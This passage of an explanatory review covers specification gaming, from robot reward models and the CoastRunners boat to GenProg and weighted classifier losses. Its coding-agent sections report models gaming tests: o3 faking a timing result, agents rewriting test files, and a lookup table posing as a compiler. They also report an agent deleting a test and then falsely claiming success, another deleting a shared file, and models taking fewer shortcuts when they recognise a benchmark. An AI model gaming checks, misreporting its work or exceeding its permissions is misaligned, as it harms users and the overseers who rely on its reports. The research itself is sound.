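Other experiments on real robots have had much better results with general reward models. The table shows success rates over 20 trials, before and after reinforcement learning. The first two rows come from Lee and colleagues, who also trained the robot on rewards from a person. The other rows come from Liang and colleagues.

| Reward model | Task | Before | After | After training on a person's rewards |
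|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| RoboReward | Pull out a drawer | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| Robometer | A task with one stage | 20% | 85% | – |
| Robometer | A task with two stages | 20% | 70% | – |

These gains leave limited room for hidden mistakes, because a robot that succeeds in 85 per cent of trials can act on the wrong object in at most 15 per cent. Liang and colleagues report that training on Robometer taught their robot to stop moving the wrong object, the opposite of what happened with the drawers.

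The two results are compatible if Robometer can tell some objects apart better than others. Drawers in a cabinet look alike and differ mainly in position, while objects on a table often differ in colour and shape. The stacking scores support this explanation, since stacks of a nearly red decoy averaged between .52 and .67, while stacks of a blue one averaged less than .2. The instruction in the RoboReward drawer task was to pull the drawer out, so the robot did not have to choose between drawers by position.

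Luo and colleagues studied two tasks, both with a plausible wrong object within the robot's reach, and don't claim to measure how common the problem is. Wrong-object failures increased in 11 of the 20 runs with the restricted form of training. Another reward model, LIV, caused no clear increase in any of its six drawer runs. The experiments show that success and a specific failure can increase together, which success rates from other studies would not reveal.

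Reward models can also be useful without being very accurate. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on the assumption that progress in a successful video increases steadily with time, so a frame 70 per cent of the way through gets a label of 0.7. They built three separate models, to compare two moments, estimate progress and recognise completion. The progress model came within 0.2 of the label only about half the time. Still, all three led to better results than the imitation policy in simulation, and the progress model did best. Using its scores to select what the robot should copy also improved performance on four real tasks.

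An unadapted vision-language model can fail much more obviously. Gumbsch and colleagues asked one whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg and used its answers as the reward. The model often reported success when the robot had only picked the nut up. During training, the reward rose steadily while the true success rate stayed at zero.

Demo2Reward improves the vision model's instruction before training, replacing the general question of whether the task is done with a more specific description of what "done" looks like. A second model revises the wording, and the program tests each version on clips that a person has labelled as complete or incomplete, taken from 3 to 10 demonstrations. The improved instructions helped robots learn across several simulated tasks, and a real arm learned to put a lid on a pot.

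Even the search for an instruction needs a score, and this one also has a loophole. To avoid false rewards, Gumbsch and colleagues rate an instruction by

share of incomplete clips correctly rejected + 0.01 × share of complete clips correctly accepted

A perfect instruction scores 1.01. One that accepts every complete clip but also 2 per cent of the incomplete ones scores 0.99. An instruction that makes the model answer "no" to every clip scores 1.00, although a robot could learn nothing from it. The researchers found that the search rarely recovered once it reached such an instruction, so they ran it several times, with different starting points and models, and kept the instruction with the highest score.

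## The same failure outside robotics: a boat race, program repair and coding agents

The search that chose an instruction that made a vision model answer "no" to every clip gamed a score without moving a robot. Systems without bodies often game their scores. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning.

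People who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circle to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

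In an invented example, a boat that finishes the course in 60 seconds and hits 30 targets worth 100 points each scores 3,000. A boat that instead circles three reappearing targets, hitting all three every five seconds, scores 3,600 in the same minute and can keep circling.

The circling bicycle had a similar incentive, but its designers had added the faulty reward themselves, while the boat's score came with the game. That score works well enough for people because they already want to win the race. In both cases, a reward for net progress would have removed the gain from circling.

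OpenAI proposed three remedies. An agent could imitate people, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate its attempts, and OpenAI thought that even a little feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer the usual goal from them. OpenAI warned that with this last approach, an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might underrate the danger where leaving it is serious, and a neural network that infers rewards might give high scores to meaningless behaviour. Human raters can also be fooled. A year later, OpenAI found that a simulated hand had learned to look as if it was grasping an object without doing so.

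### Programs that passed by doing nothing

Software developers often use a set of tests to describe what a program should do. Each test runs the program and checks the result. GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty programs, uses the number of tests passed as its fitness function. Lehman and colleagues include three of its stranger results in their collection of anecdotes.

MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. The tests only checked that the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. A complete test would also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. Those two conditions define sorting exactly without prescribing a method, but few robot tasks have such a short and complete definition.

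In a second experiment, programs scored higher the closer their output came to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring function gave full marks when the files were missing, so the other programs benefited too. Comparing outputs was sound, but the researchers had stored the target where the programs could change it. In a third project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that used none because they slept forever.

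Researchers eventually got proper repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions. GenProg had only the number of tests passed and no information about the purpose of a test. Language models that write code can also read the tests and the instructions.

### How often coding agents game their tests

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and try again after a failure. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that developers train such models by reinforcement learning on real software projects, and reward a model for solving a task when its code passes a set of tests.

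METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that an early version of OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually gamed the scoring in every run. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to take almost no time.

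METR suspects that RE-Bench had the higher rate partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function there. The tasks may also have been harder. METR's searches missed some cases, so the true rates were probably higher.

It can be hard to decide whether a clever solution counts as gaming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this difficulty by changing the tests in two established sets of coding problems to contradict the written task. In one problem, the correct answer was 2 but the altered test expected 3. The instructions gave the written task priority over the tests, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail the tests, and every pass was gaming.

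GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, passed 76 per cent of the altered tasks based on real bugs in large projects when one expected value was wrong, and 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the short, self-contained problems with one wrong value. None of these tasks could be passed honestly, so the figures do not show how often GPT-5 would game an ordinary task.

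By mid-2026, gaming was common enough to spoil measurements of ability. METR (2026) detected it more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, the model can complete half the time, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted gamed runs as failures, as it usually does. It could exceed 270 hours if METR treated those runs differently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

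Some newer models have much lower rates. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates were all for OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

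Each scenario ran five times, and a rate of 0.8 per cent is about one run in 125. A low rate may also depend on the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a quick and tentative check on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model took shortcuts in about 10 per cent of runs across a set of environments, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment designed to encourage shortcuts, the rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the prompt included a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. If the effect is general, tests that a model can recognise as tests will understate how often it takes shortcuts in ordinary work.

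*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in around 2 per cent. One agent, for example, deleted a failing test that it could not convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. This rate covers only severe cases of one behaviour, so it cannot be compared with the benchmark figures.

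It is also unclear whether more capable models game more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews several comparisons with conflicting results. Two found more gaming in more capable models, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. A third found that more capable models gamed less. Pan and colleagues also had mixed results when they enlarged the networks of simulated agents.

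### How coding agents differ from robots

The boat-racing agent had no general knowledge of races, so it could not have known that players were supposed to finish. METR contrasts it with o3, which could often describe the user's intention correctly. After o3 planned the trick with the graphics program, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that it had followed the intention. The answers show that o3 could classify its plan afterwards, but not that this information affected its choice of plan.

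Telling o3 what was wanted did not help much. METR tried several additions to the prompt on one task, with 20 runs each. The model planned to game the score in 80 per cent of runs, both with the original prompt and when the prompt told it not to cheat. When the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended, the figure was 95 per cent. With so few runs, that increase could be chance, but there was no sign of a large improvement.

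Zhong and colleagues had more success with instructions. Their strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. In a separate experiment, they let models end the task and ask for a person.

| Change | Type of task | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Short problems | 92% to 1% | Over 85% to 33% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Large projects | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% |

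Both changes gave the model an acceptable option when it could not pass, whereas METR's additions only ruled something out. That may explain part of the difference, but the tasks and some of the models also differed. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Most of the robots in earlier sections could change their score only by acting on the objects it measured, but a coding agent with access to its test files can also rewrite them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did this in more than 79 per cent of their gamed runs on the contradictory tests from large projects. Hiding the tests reduced gaming to almost zero, but it also lowered the agents' success on the original tasks, which had no contradictory tests. Read-only access restored that success, though agents could still write code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

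Physics does not limit these exploits the way it limits a robot's. A falling creature needs height to gain speed, and the Khepera robots in the corridor crashed if they drove too fast, but a program can receive a perfect score for speed without doing the calculation. Robot engineers can expose simulator exploits by testing on real hardware. Software has no equivalent step unless developers run the program on something new.

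Another difference is that training rewards a robot's exploit and so strengthens it, while a language model in one of these evaluations receives no reward. METR takes the model's behaviour as evidence that similar exploits earned reward during training. Gui similarly argues that training environments with leaked answers taught models to look for them. Gui's evidence is an experiment in which the answer could not leak, yet nearly every model still tried to find it, mostly on the hardest problems.

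### Tests that cover too little or too much

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, supplied the missing check with a second set of tests that agents never saw. Their 30 tasks ranged from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests mostly checked one feature at a time, and the hidden ones combined the same features as a user would. The measure of gaming was

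gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In one of the most extreme cases, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into computer instructions. The agent instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and looked up the answer for each test. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but the search program discarded it because the table scored higher.

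Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped records could not use columns from the part that joined tables. This still fits the definition of specification gaming, since the program scored well without doing its job. But it looks more like unfinished work than cheating, so a large gap between visible and hidden test scores does not by itself show that an agent chose to cheat.

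Zhao and colleagues tried the obvious fix, adding the missing combinations to the visible tests, with mixed results. The gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy many conflicting demands on closely connected code. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed. As with penalties for walking robots, more detail helped when the agent could use the information and did little when the task was too hard.

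A test can also be more specific than the task it checks. OpenAI found a hidden test that required two spaces at the start of a line where the example in the instructions had one, so a program that followed the instructions would fail. In an earlier set of coding problems, OpenAI found tests that could reject correct repairs because the tests allowed only one reading of a vague request.

This kind of mismatch may encourage gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where gaming was easy. Three commercial agents wrote the expected answers directly into their programs for between 0 and 2.1 per cent of 145 clear problems. On nine problems whose tests rejected some reasonable solutions, the rates were 22 to 44 per cent. These higher rates represent only two to four cases per agent, but the difference is large.

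Training can turn a rare exploit into a common one. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, in which further training by reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) studied the process in a small language model by planting an exploit. The model had to write short texts that satisfied rules such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. Without mentioning it, the company also rewarded the word "silver":

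score = (1 − h) × visible score + h × hidden score

The visible score depended on the rules, the hidden score was 1 if the text contained "silver" and 0 if not, and h set the balance between them.

| How the visible score worked | Training steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|
| All the rules or nothing | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule | 47 |
| Any one rule | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | 58 |
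| Average over seven rules | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the visible score was almost impossible to earn, and fairly fast when it was so easy to earn that the model already had full marks. In both cases, every attempt got nearly the same visible score, so most of the differences the algorithm learned from came from the hidden reward. A gradual score on a moderately difficult task gave the model something else to improve.

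Prime Intellect then banned the letter "v", which should have ruled out "silver". Instead, the word spread more readily, because the ban made a high visible score harder to reach. A rule against a known exploit can therefore make the exploit more attractive if the rule also makes the real task harder. The experiments used a planted word and models with one to three billion parameters, far smaller than a current coding agent. The table gives one figure per version, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

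### When the right trade-off makes a worse training loss

In the cases so far, the score omitted something or measured the wrong thing. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that a score can express people's priorities correctly and still work poorly for training. The study looked at image classifiers, which learn by minimising a loss function. This plays the same role as a robot's cost function, but it penalises mistaken predictions.

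Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose doctors consider it 99 times as bad. An engineer can build this into training by giving errors on pneumonia cases 99 times the weight. The alternative is to train with a neutral loss, so that the classifier estimates the probability q of pneumonia as accurately as it can, and to adjust the estimate afterwards:

adjusted prediction = 99q / (99q + (1 − q))

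The adjusted prediction is above one half whenever q is above 1 per cent, so the system flags any X-ray with more than a 1 per cent chance of pneumonia.

Autor and colleagues compared the two methods on four chest conditions and two sets of everyday images, giving one class 99 times the weight each time. They judged both by the weighted loss (lower is better), which the first method had trained to minimise.

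| Class with the extra weight | Loss after weighted training | Loss after neutral training and adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Each figure is the average of five runs. In every row except lung infiltration, the worst run with neutral training beat the best run with weighted training. The benefit for final decisions was smaller. A measure of their usefulness rose by 5.8 per cent for pneumonia and did not change for an enlarged heart or lung infiltration.

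Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two jobs that a classifier does at once, learning what an image indicates and choosing an answer. The weights are right for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. For example, suppose half of a group of patients have a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia and the other half a 50 per cent chance. With the weights, the best predictions are 92 per cent for the first half and 99 per cent for the second. Because these predictions are so similar, learning to tell the two groups apart lowers the weighted loss by less than 0.01, compared with 0.10 for the neutral loss, with the losses scaled as in the paper.

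At very low probabilities, the weights can strengthen the incentive instead, so the paper doesn't rule out that weighted training could be better for some easy problems. The later adjustment is also essential, because without it, neutral predictions did significantly worse on the weighted loss than predictions from weighted training.

This suggests applying specific preferences when a system chooses what to do, rather than when it learns about the world. In some robots, a planner can use a model of movement that engineers have trained only for accuracy, while the cost function sets how much a collision matters compared with a delay. The designer can then change that balance without retraining the model, much as the operator of the simulated Atlas humanoid changed the cost weights while it moved.

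A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually has no such division. It learns directly which actions earn reward, so a designer cannot simply add the preferences afterwards, and the result for classifiers may not apply. A neutral loss can also be gamed. Rogero cites pneumonia classifiers that learned to identify scans from hospitals with higher rates of the disease and performed much worse on unfamiliar scans.
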